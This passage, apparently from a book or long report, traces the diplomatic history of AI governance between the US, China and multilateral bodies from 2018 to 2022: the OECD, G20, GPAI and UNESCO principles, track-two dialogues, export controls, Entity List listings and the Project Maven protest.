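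The texts overlap more on ethics. In *Noema* magazine, Gabbott compares a statement by a Chinese industry alliance, which says AI should not leave disadvantaged people worse off, with a White House draft that asks developers to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. The wording is similar enough that officials could use either as a starting point for talks. But Gabbott points out that China's use of AI surveillance against minorities falls far short of the rights the Beijing principles promise. States that agree on a word such as "privacy" may still weigh it differently against security.

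Neither Chinese text was deep by the test that Downs and colleagues proposed, since nobody had to do anything differently. The texts were mainly useful for diplomacy, because a foreign researcher who wanted to discuss AGI or an AI race with Chinese colleagues could now point to a document that leading Chinese institutions had endorsed.

### Expert meetings on AGI and the great powers

Western safety researchers were meanwhile discussing how to coordinate with China, mostly without Chinese colleagues. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, devoted its 2018 strategy meeting to AGI and the great powers. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues describe the meeting in the white paper *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers*. About fifty people took part, including staff from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain and the Future of Humanity Institute. The participant list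 includes a professor from Hong Kong but nobody from an institution in mainland China.

Duettmann and her co-authors acknowledged that their mostly Western backgrounds limited their view. They gave the example of defining "good" AI as AI that complies with human rights, a term Chinese officials might understand differently. They also objected to the common American picture of China as a single actor with one AI plan, because many agencies and companies there had their own aims.

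The white paper mainly advised starting with practical, low-stakes problems. Working together on those would set a precedent and build habits that the parties could use when the stakes were higher. The participants also wanted a lasting community of experts and decision-makers who trusted one another enough to coordinate quickly in a crisis. They suggested turning a race for more capable systems into a race for safer, more predictable ones.

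Starting small makes sense because each party can find out whether the other keeps its word without risking much. But a party that has kept agreements on minor questions may still break one when it has much more to gain.

The next meeting took place in San Francisco on 20 June 2019, three days after the Chinese expert committee published its principles. This time one participant gave Tsinghua University as an affiliation. *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, summarises a session on China led by Brian Tse of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. Tse proposed that Chinese and foreign developers work together on accidents, misuse, racing and the broad distribution of AI's benefits. They could do so through partnerships between laboratories, consortia of companies and universities, or networks of experts.

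Tse chose developers because their contacts might continue even if relations between their governments worsened. He thought the time was right because President Xi Jinping had written to an AI conference in Shanghai in 2018 that China was willing to work with other countries on AI development and security. The session also included the main objection, that even well-meant technical exchange could lead to uses that harm another country's security.

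The summary contains some of the best evidence of how deep cooperation on safety was in mid-2019, because the participants were trying to arrange cooperation and had no reason to play down what already existed. More than ten organisations outside China were working on making AGI beneficial, but relatively few people in China were doing so full time. There was "no existing mechanism" for Chinese and foreign organisations to reduce risks together.

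In another session, Pindar Wong, from a Hong Kong blockchain project, suggested a more speculative plan in which AI chips would create a verifiable record of the training they do and issue digital tokens for it. A sudden jump in one developer's tokens would warn the others that it might be pulling far ahead, and they could then try to slow development or arrange a pause.

This was an early attempt at mutual inspection, which was missing from almost everything else in these years. The scheme would work only if chip makers in both countries adopted it and nobody trained a large model on unregistered chips. According to the session's own summary, blockchains are slow and the scheme would need both incentives and punishments. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests a further problem, because developers who can see how close a rival is may take more risks to stay ahead.

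### The argument that mistrust rests partly on misunderstanding

On 11 and 12 July 2019, researchers from Cambridge met colleagues from Chinese, Japanese and other British institutions to discuss trust between cultures. Several participants said they knew of or had attended events on Chinese AI progress whose organisers had excluded Chinese participants. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone, Yi Zeng and two other researchers from Cambridge and Beijing used the discussion in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, published in May 2020. They argue that misunderstanding contributes more to mistrust between cultures than people often suppose, and disagreement about basic values less.

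Their most striking example is China's 2017 plan. In the English translation that most Americans read, China would become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would "dominate the industries of AI". Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, says the plan meant *a* primary centre, one among several.

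Chinese has no word for "a" or "the", so the phrase allows both readings. Schmidt's version went well beyond either reading. But the State Council also wanted China's AI to be world-leading overall by 2030, which was an ambitious aim however the phrase is translated. Fu Ying also had an interest in making the plan sound less threatening. A better translation might have softened the American reaction, but the United States would still have had a serious competitor.

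Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors found similar problems on other subjects. Many Western accounts described China's social credit system as a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens, but scholars who had studied it found separate schemes, with financial institutions giving most of the scores. Widely reported American figures for Chinese public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. Chinese participants at the workshop said that people in China often treated the United States as the whole of the West and so missed Europe's different approach to privacy.

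They also cited the Chinese government's November 2019 ban on 100 apps for misusing personal data as evidence that China does regulate privacy. The ban counters the claim that Chinese companies can do as they like with data, but it doesn't address many Western critics' main worry, which is what the Chinese state does with data.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that no amount of explanation would resolve some disagreements, such as those over the relationship between the individual and the state and the links between civilian and military research. Like Stix and Maas, they suggest looking for rules that each side can support for its own reasons. The philosopher Charles Taylor made the same argument about human rights, which Buddhists and Western liberals can both defend on very different grounds.

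One objection is that such rules may end up with too little content to mean anything. The paper cites Wong, who makes this criticism of information ethics in general. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule with several independent justifications should last longer than one with a single justification, because people can abandon one argument for it and still have reason to keep it. That seems right when the rule is specific, such as a ban on a particular weapon. It is less convincing for principles as broad as those of 2019, because the parties may agree on both the reasons and the wording and still act differently.

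They also argue that experts can influence powerful states and companies. Arms-control specialists helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach a shared understanding of nuclear risks, and environmental scientists helped governments coordinate policies to protect the ozone layer. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. But the AI examples come mainly from the United States and Europe, where employees and academics can campaign openly. Chinese experts may have influence too, but they would have to use it differently.

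The paper recommends inexpensive measures: translating important documents, holding major AI conferences on different continents, and exchanging doctoral students and young researchers. The biggest gap in its argument is that it leaves the balance of power between states largely to later research. Correcting mistranslations can ease the fears they cause, but two governments that understand each other perfectly may still race if each knows that the other would use an advantage against it.

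### Track-two dialogues

In a track-two dialogue, experts or former officials from different countries meet without speaking for their governments. In his interview with Gabbott, Ó hÉigeartaigh compared such contacts to the Pugwash conferences, at which American and Soviet scientists kept talking throughout the Cold War. Experts can keep meeting when officials can't, and governments can deny responsibility for what the experts say. But because the participants don't speak for their governments, they can't promise anything on a government's behalf.

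The Cambridge and Beijing researchers turned their collaboration into a series of workshops. The International Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance's *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists Cambridge, Tsinghua and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as organisers of the 2021 meeting. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng chaired the third annual workshop on 9 December 2022, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023). Baidu had left the Partnership on AI more than two years earlier.

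The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI in military affairs in October 2019. It was still running in 2024, when the American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI.

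## 2018 to 2021: governments agree on principles for AI

While experts met in track-two dialogues, governments negotiated directly. Between 2018 and 2021 they adopted five main texts on AI and founded one joint body. Only two of these six included both the United States and China.

| Agreement | Form of cooperation | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 vision on AI, June 2018 | Principles | In | Out |
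| OECD AI Principles, May 2019 | Principles, with reports on progress | In | Out |
| G20 AI Principles, June 2019 | Principles | In | In |
| UN guiding principles on autonomous weapons, November 2019 | Principles | In | In |
| Global Partnership on AI (an advisory body), June 2020 | Joint body | In | Out |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, November 2021 | Principles, with reports on progress | Out | In |

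None of these agreements went as far as mutual inspection or binding limits.

### The G7 at Charlevoix

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Its innovation ministers discussed AI in Montreal in March 2018. Their statement, G7 (2018), built on a vision of "human-centric AI" from a ministers' meeting in Turin the year before. In June the G7's leaders met at Charlevoix, Quebec, and made twelve commitments on AI.

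Three of the twelve commitments in the G7's *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* mention safety. The leaders promised to promote "research and development by industry in safety, assurance, data quality, and data security", to encourage companies to address safety and potential misuse when they invest in AI, and to foster initiatives that "promote safety and transparency". They did not define safety or set a deadline, and they left most of the work to companies.

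The G7 leaders' first text on AI combined cooperation among allies with a grievance against a competitor. In the twelfth commitment, the leaders said they would address "discriminatory trade practices, such as forced technology transfer", which means requiring a foreign company to hand over its know-how as a condition of doing business in a country. They also objected to rules that force companies to store data locally or disclose their source code. They named no country, but American and European officials had complained for years about Chinese practices of this kind.

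President Donald Trump withdrew his endorsement of the summit's main communiqué within hours of leaving, after quarrelling with the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, over tariffs. According to Research Money's *G7 leaders commit to STI concerns*, Canadian science and technology organisations wanted action "beyond signatures on a piece of paper".

### How the OECD wrote its principles

The OECD took longer to prepare its text. Andrew Wyckoff, its director for science and technology, traced the work to a G7 ministers' meeting in Japan in April 2016 (Wyckoff 2019, *AI at the OECD*). In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to set up an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019.

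The OECD list of participants includes delegates from more than twenty governments, along with trade unionists, academics and privacy campaigners. IBM and Microsoft had seats through the OECD's business committee, and Verity Harding of DeepMind and Jack Clark of OpenAI were invited experts. Russia sent two delegates and Singapore sent one, but nobody on the list represented China.

Government officials then turned the experts' work into a draft and approved it in March 2019. On 22 May, ministers adopted the draft in Paris as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. All 36 members adopted it, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

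It has five principles for anyone who builds or operates AI and five recommendations for governments. Under the safety principle, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should not "pose unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions.

This wording covers most of what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called accidents, and it adds misuse that a developer could have foreseen. But "unreasonable" doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and the OECD gave nobody the job of deciding. Loss of control, the futurists' main fear, received little attention in 2019. The OECD added a clause on it only in May 2024, calling for mechanisms to ensure that people can override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

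An OECD recommendation has no legal force, but governments that adopt one make a political commitment, and the others expect them to do their best to carry it out. The OECD also compares countries' progress, so a government that does nothing may face some embarrassment. The Charlevoix commitments did not create even this weak pressure.

The Trump administration supported the principles although it had been withdrawing from international agreements. An OECD official told the National Observer (*Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence*, 2019) that the Americans wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology. They worried that Europe was becoming the world's rule-maker after its data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital policy division, said the United States had compromised throughout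 the negotiation.

The text also suited American policy. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, described it in Paris as the work of "America and likeminded democracies", according to Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles*. He linked it to "light touch" policies that encourage innovation. MIT Technology Review's *America and its economic allies announce a democratic vision for AI* contrasted the principles with China's use of face recognition to watch ethnic minorities. Wyckoff was more inclusive, saying the OECD's ambition went "far beyond our membership".

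Fiona Alexander of the US Commerce Department, who had sat on the expert group, called the agreement the first significant step in a global approach (Alexander 2019, *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*). But Pressman and Lashinsky (2019) called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff" in the *Fortune* newsletter *Data Sheet—Trump's Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*.

### The G20 principles bring China in

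In 2019 the G20's members were the European Union and nineteen countries, including China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia. Japan held the presidency that year and put the OECD's work on the agenda. On 9 June, less than three weeks after the Paris meeting, G20 trade and digital economy ministers meeting in Tsukuba issued a statement with a set of AI principles attached (G20, 2019).

The ministers copied the OECD's language on safety almost word for word, so China and the United States had now endorsed the same sentence saying that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Both had also accepted that those who build and operate AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", although neither of the Chinese texts published that spring and summer mentioned democratic values.

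In the annex, however, the G20 (2019) "supports" the OECD's five principles but only "takes note" of its five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. The G20 therefore did not endorse the recommendation on international cooperation, under which governments should "actively cooperate to advance these principles".

Later that month the G20 leaders met in Osaka and welcomed the "non-binding G20 AI Principles" (G20, 2019). The word "non-binding" made it clear that no member had accepted a duty.

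Many ministers at the Tsukuba meeting expressed serious concern about trade tensions, according to the chairs' statement in Ibaraki Prefecture's *G20 茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合* (2020). They still agreed on AI principles. This was easier than agreeing on tariffs, partly because the principles did not require any country to give up something it was using against another.

### The Global Partnership on AI

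On 7 June 2018, just before the Charlevoix summit, Canada and France went beyond principles by calling for an international study group on AI. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), their ministers proposed that government experts work with scientists, companies and civil society, supported by a small permanent staff. They said the group "must be able to work independently" to study the technology and the consequences of its use.

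That December, at a G7 conference in Montreal, Trudeau and the French digital affairs minister announced a mandate for what they now called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They modeled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published climate research and tells governments what scientists know. A similar panel for AI could have given rival governments a shared account of the dangers, even if they disagreed about what to do.

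The Prime Minister of Canada published a broad mandate for the panel. The panel would write reports at its members' request and consider science, the economy, human rights, culture and geopolitics. The eight sample themes included data, the future of work and trust in AI. Accidents and loss of control were not among them, though they could have come under "Responsible AI and Human Rights".

#### American resistance

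By May 2019 the other G7 members except the United States had agreed to discuss the panel's design, as had the European Union, India and New Zealand. The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was a draft that would commit prospective members to taking part and to making the panel "a global point of reference" for AI research and good practice.

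Simonite (2020) reported the dispute for WIRED in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*. By then the planners had renamed the panel the Global Partnership on AI. Lynne Parker, the White House's deputy chief technology officer, said the partnership "could be too heavy-handed" and thought it would duplicate the OECD's work. She also thought it would be unethical to restrict AI so much that people no longer wanted to use it.

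Her first objection was hard to reconcile with the plan, since the Partnership would have no power to bind states or regulate companies. It makes more sense as a worry about what the Partnership might lead to. The climate panel has no regulatory power either, but governments and campaigners use its findings to argue for limits on emissions. Her duplication argument was stronger, because the OECD already had a network of AI experts and a text that the United States had signed.

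Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, raised the matter with Kratsios in Washington in December 2019. He told the magazine there was "a common consensus but for one country". To persuade the Americans, he pointed to China, where the authorities used face recognition to strengthen their control. He argued that Western countries would need common rules if they did not want a "Chinese model". American officials were therefore not the only ones to argue that cooperation on AI would help democracies against China.

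#### Why the United States joined

The United States reversed its position and agreed to join the Partnership in May 2020, while it held the G7 presidency. In Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020), Kratsios presented the Partnership as a check on China's approach to AI. He compared it to American efforts to limit Chinese companies' role in 5G mobile networks. He said Covid-19 had made the matter more urgent, citing Chinese software that restricted citizens' movements according to a colour-coded health score. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), a newspaper article from the same week, described a "stark choice" between visions of AI.

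Kratsios gave the Associated Press another reason. He said American officials had insisted that the Partnership would neither set standards nor make policy, according to the Inquirer's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*. A year of negotiation had changed its scope.

The two reasons don't fit together well. Kratsios complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for face recognition at the United Nations, but he had insisted that the Partnership would not set standards. The Partnership could therefore hardly compete with China over standards, although it could help democracies agree on a position to defend elsewhere.

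The change of scope probably mattered more to the US decision to join than the public emphasis on China suggests. Washington had already sanctioned Chinese AI companies over surveillance when Parker was still rejecting the plan in January. By May it had won the concession it wanted, and the pandemic had made its criticism of Beijing much sharper. Citing China gave an administration that disliked international bodies a way to explain joining one. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) suggested that officials feared China would gain too much influence inside the group if the US stayed out, but China wasn't a member.

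G7 technology ministers agreed on 28 May to launch the Partnership, and it began work in mid-June with fifteen founding members. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* lists them as the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. The membership extended beyond Western powers but excluded China, the country the Partnership most needed to include if it was to prevent a race, according to Trudeau and Macron's shared account of AI.

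#### What became of it

The Partnership set up working groups on responsible AI, data, the future of work, and innovation. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Asilomar principles, co-chaired the responsible AI group. The OECD provided the secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts. More countries joined over the next few years, but China did not.

The Partnership was a joint body with staff, money and projects, so it was a larger commitment to cooperation than any of the period's principles. But its members kept control of their own policies, and it never gained anything like the climate panel's authority. In July 2024 they merged it with the OECD's work on AI, forming a combined partnership of 44 countries, which gave some support to Parker's concern about duplication. The idea of a scientific panel survived in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led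 and which grew out of the first safety summit in 2023.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

In 2014, governments began discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks took place under a UN convention that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, and China, Russia and the United States took part. In 2018, government experts agreed on ten guiding principles, and in 2019 they added an eleventh, on the interaction between people and machines. The convention's parties endorsed all eleven that November.

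The principles affirm that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They also call for risk assessments and measures to reduce risk as part of a weapon's design, development, testing and deployment. Weapon safety was a more useful subject than anything in the G20's text for a state worried about accidents between nuclear powers.

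Dozens of states wanted a treaty banning or restricting such weapons. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. The United States and Russia opposed a new treaty, and either could block one because the convention works by consensus. A review conference in December 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate. The governments that would have given up the most under a treaty had accepted only existing law and some principles for applying it.

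### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, had by far the widest membership. In November 2021 its 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The United States was not among them, because the Trump administration had withdrawn the country from UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023 under President Joe Biden.

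UNESCO defined safety risks as "unwanted harms" and security risks as vulnerability to attack, and said states should address, prevent and eliminate both throughout a system's life. Taken literally, eliminating unwanted harm is more demanding than avoiding "unreasonable" risk, which was the OECD's aim. But no engineer could promise it for a complex system, and UNESCO set no penalty for failing.

In an unusually specific clause, members agreed that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This would have been a real limit if governments had followed it. China supported the recommendation even though it already used AI to watch Uyghurs and other minorities on a large scale, so it evidently did not expect to have to obey the clause. Critics could still cite the clause against Beijing.

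UNESCO has since helped dozens of governments assess whether their laws and institutions are ready for AI. This help may matter most in countries that had no part in the other texts. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a UN advisory body examined some of the most prominent efforts to govern AI and found that the G7 countries were party to all of them, while more than a hundred states were party to none. The body must have left UNESCO's recommendation out of its count, since nearly every state adopted it.

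### Effects on law and conduct

The best evidence that any of these texts changed the law is the adoption of the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use the definition in their laws or guidance. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which does impose legal duties, follows it closely. A common definition makes it easier for a company to work out which countries' rules apply to its product, but it does not determine how safe the product must be. The EU wrote its safety requirements itself.

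Non-binding principles have had a larger effect before. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines also had no legal force, but many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia are based on them, according to the OECD (2019). The European Union drew on them for its data-protection law, which took effect in 2018. Principles can shape law a generation later, when legislators need a model and a respected one exists, but AI companies may move too fast for governments to wait that long.

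National policies are weaker evidence of the OECD principles' influence. Brookings noted that Canada had issued rules for its government's use of AI, Singapore a model framework for companies, and the United States guidance for federal agencies. These policies fit the principles, but the governments might have written them anyway. The Canadian directive predates the OECD text by some weeks.

The OECD reviewed its recommendation in 2024 and concluded that countries were implementing it and that it remained a useful reference, though an organisation's review of its own text is not a strict test. By the OECD's count, the number of formal adopters had grown slowly, from 42 countries in 2019 to 46 in December 2023, and China was still not one of them.

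None of this is evidence that a laboratory delayed a system or a government gave up a use of AI because of these texts. The texts were shallow by Downs and colleagues' test. Their main achievement was a shared vocabulary, which Bucknall and colleagues would call coordination.

### The argument from nine G20 presidencies

Turobov (2025) argues in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* that such texts deserve more credit. He and colleagues at AIxGEO, Cambridge's project on AI and geopolitics, examined 71 official G20 documents from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024. They found no language of competition, race or rivalry in passages about governing AI.

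Turobov attributes this to deliberate work. In 2016, under China, the G20 described AI as part of a "New Industrial Revolution" that required all countries to work together. Japan added the principles in 2019. Saudi Arabia maintained the commitments during the pandemic, and Italy applied them to workers' rights. In 2023, under India, members acknowledged the economic damage from the war in Ukraine and still promised to cooperate on AI governance. In 2024, under Brazil, they discussed biased algorithms in hiring. Cooperation continued whether a democracy, a monarchy or an authoritarian state held the presidency. Turobov concludes that the G20 kept its members' other disputes from disrupting their work on AI governance, and that an AI race is therefore not inevitable.

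G20 documents reveal little about rivalry because members adopt them by consensus, and neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a sentence describing it as the other's opponent. The documents would probably have used the same cooperative wording whether the two countries were cooperating or racing. Over these nine years, the United States sanctioned Chinese AI companies and restricted their access to advanced chips, while the G20's language on AI stayed friendly.

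Turobov concedes that technical collaboration may be limited in practice, and that the G20 has hardly touched market power or who owns AI systems and profits from them. But he argues that the documents give governments reference points for aligning their rules and something to return to when tensions ease. They may also make it harder for a government to reject cooperation openly. Turobov works for a project that Harding directs, but his argument relies on documents anyone can read, not on her recollections.

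Governments behave as though the words have some value. American officials spent a year negotiating over what the Global Partnership could do, and the G20's ministers deliberately supported one half of the OECD text and only noted the other. People rarely bargain that hard over something that doesn't affect them. But much of the bargaining was about removing obligations, which is a reason to think the remaining text was easy to accept.

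Just before South Africa's summit in November 2025, Turobov wondered whether the pattern would continue under an American administration that had broken with earlier multilateral approaches. The United States boycotted the summit, accusing South Africa of mistreating its white minority, and the other members adopted a declaration without it.

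## 2018 to 2022: trade war, blacklists and export controls

While diplomats were agreeing on principles for AI, other American officials were restricting trade and research with China. They started in 2018 with tariffs that had little to do with AI. By October 2022 they were trying to stop China from buying or making the chips used to train the most capable AI systems.

### The tariffs and the export law of 2018

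In March 2018 the US Trade Representative completed an investigation under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the government to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. He concluded that China pressed American companies to hand over technology, backed purchases of American technology firms and supported hackers who stole trade secrets. From July the United States charged a 25 per cent tariff on Chinese goods worth about $34 billion a year, and by September its new tariffs covered goods worth about $250 billion. China replied with tariffs of its own.

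The tariffs had little direct effect on AI research, since they made goods such as circuit boards more expensive but didn't stop American and Chinese researchers from writing papers together. The Trade Representative's findings probably mattered more, because they gave officials a reason to see ordinary business links with China as a way of losing technology.

Congress acted on the same worry in the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence act. Fergusson and Kerr of the Congressional Research Service explain in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) that American governments had struggled for decades to balance security against exporters' interests. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) points out that the Act mostly wrote existing practice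 into permanent law. The main new requirement was to identify "emerging" and "foundational" technologies essential to national security and to control their export.

The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2018) defines "export" under the Act to include giving technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, unless that person is a permanent resident or has protected status. An American laboratory could therefore need a licence to show controlled technology to a Chinese employee. The Commerce Department had to require a licence for exports of any emerging technology on the new list to countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

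Congress also told officials to use controls only as far as necessary and to consider the harm to American industry. It noted that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when buyers can get the same goods elsewhere.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system, asked for public comments that November on what to control. Its notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), listed neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision, machine translation and AI chips as candidates. The entries under AI covered most of the field. But the Bureau said it did not want to extend its powers to "fundamental research", roughly meaning research that scientists intend to publish.

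The list led to very little regulation at first. In January 2020 the Bureau restricted one narrow kind of software, which trains neural networks to recognise objects in aerial and satellite images. Until the chip rule of 2022, the US government relied mainly on restrictions against particular organisations.

### Huawei and the Xinjiang listings

Exporters may need a licence to supply an organisation on the Entity List with goods that others can buy freely. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It can list an organisation without a conviction if it has reasonable cause to believe that the organisation is acting, or may act, against American security or foreign policy. The committee adds organisations by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them.

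On 16 May 2019 the committee's listing of Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, and 68 of its affiliates in China and abroad took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gave as the reason a criminal indictment alleging that Huawei had evaded sanctions on Iran. The stated reason did not involve AI, but the affiliates included HiSilicon, which designed Huawei's AI chips, and officials were to refuse licences by default.

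A week later Trump suggested that Huawei might form part of a trade deal. This made it harder to persuade Beijing that the listing was purely about law enforcement, because governments do not normally bargain over security threats in trade talks. In 2020 the Commerce Department barred foreign factories from using American technology to make Huawei's chips unless they had a licence.

The listing soon affected scientific publishing. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional body that publishes many computing journals, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing and editing papers. Lin's *IEEE reverses ban on Huawei after backlash from Chinese scientists* reports that ten Chinese science associations condemned the ban in an open letter. On 2 June, IEEE (2019) lifted the ban in a statement that replaced its statement of 22 May. The South China Morning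 Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees peer review process* reports that the US government had told IEEE that export controls did not cover its publishing work.

The law had never required the ban. IEEE had misjudged how far the rules went and learned this only after appealing to the government. NeurIPS made a similar mistake in 2026, so the 2019 clarification did not end the confusion among other scientific bodies.

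The next large listing was directly about AI. On 9 October 2019 the United States listed 28 Chinese organisations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) linked to repression, mass detention and "high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in the region, and the other eight were companies, including the facial-recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua.

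Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the listing would ensure that American technology was "not used to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. Others suspected a commercial motive. Trade negotiators were about to meet in Washington, and Smolaks (2019) joked in *The US hits major Chinese AI companies with export controls* that the White House was running out of things to tax. The listing did hurt a leading competitor, SenseTime, which was then the world's most valuable AI start-up.

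The human-rights reason is still more convincing here than the security reason was for Huawei. There was extensive evidence of surveillance and detention in Xinjiang, and listing the police bureaus brought no obvious benefit to American companies. Officials may well have had both motives.

American universities now had to reconsider partnerships they had recently welcomed. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began reviewing a joint project with SenseTime, according to a Bloomberg report cited by WorldECR (2019), a trade-law journal. In February 2020, MIT ended a research agreement with iFlytek. The listing did not forbid joint papers, but a university that continued a partnership would have had to keep controlled goods and technology from its partner and defend the partnership in public.

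### Military-civil fusion and limits on students

Many of the later restrictions were a response to a Chinese policy called military-civil fusion, which aims to have companies, universities and the armed forces share technology, staff and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of a new commission to direct it in 2017. The State Council's July 2017 AI plan applied the policy to AI.

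China's leaders did this because much of the country's best AI work took place in private companies, while the armed forces bought most of their equipment from slow state-owned manufacturers. The Pentagon had the same problem and had opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2015. American companies could refuse military contracts with little legal risk, but Chinese companies had less freedom to do so, and a 2017 Chinese law required every organisation to support the state's intelligence work.

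American officials concluded that a civilian partner in China might pass technology on to the military whether or not it wanted to. This was a reasonable worry about the system as a whole, but the policy of sharing was much weaker evidence that any particular student or company had passed anything on.

Restrictions on people began in June 2018, when the State Department limited visas for some Chinese graduate students in robotics, aviation and advanced manufacturing to one year. In May 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that supported military-civil fusion, under an immigration law that lets the president suspend the entry of foreigners whose presence he considers harmful. By September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. CSET later estimated that the policy could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 new graduate students a year, most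 of them in science and engineering.

Prosecutors in the China Initiative charged academics under ordinary criminal law. The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022, after several cases against academics had collapsed and critics had accused it of bias. President Biden kept the 2020 visa ban.

These measures affected AI safety mainly by keeping researchers from meeting. Joint work often starts when a doctoral student moves abroad and keeps in touch with former teachers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his Cambridge and Beijing colleagues recommended more such exchanges in the same month that Trump signed the ban.

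### Google, Project Maven and the charge of helping China

Companies also came under pressure to choose a side. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to use machine learning on the Pentagon's drone footage. Analysts could not watch all of it, so software would mark vehicles, buildings and people for them to examine. Google won part of the work and told staff it was worth about $9 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

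After many employees learned of the contract in early 2018, thousands signed a letter asking Google to cancel it and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. Google said the software was for "non-offensive" uses, but the protesters pointed out that drone operators might use the same images to choose targets. In June the company said it would let the contract expire, and it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

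The protest at Google over Maven was one of the few cases in these years in which people made a company give up something it wanted to do. In that sense it had more effect than the international principles of the time. But it restricted only Google. Other companies took over the work on Maven, and Microsoft and Amazon said publicly that they would keep supplying the armed forces.

Google's critics soon contrasted its refusal with its AI centre in Beijing. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the most senior American military officer, told the Senate that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. In July the investor Peter Thiel called the company's behaviour seemingly treasonous and asked the FBI and the CIA to investigate it. Thiel had a stake in the argument, since he sat on Facebook's board and had co-founded Palantir, a defence contractor that worked on Maven.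 Google denied working with the Chinese military. Later that month Steven Mnuchin, the Treasury Secretary, said that he and Trump had looked into the matter and found nothing to worry about.

Dunford's argument depended on military-civil fusion, through which research that Google published or taught in Beijing could eventually reach the Chinese army. But research Google published in California could reach it too. In 2018 about 1,400 Google employees signed a letter criticising Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China, which Google later abandoned. Many of the protesters objected to both the American and Chinese governments' uses of the technology, a position that had become harder to defend in American politics by 2019.

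### Eric Schmidt's commission

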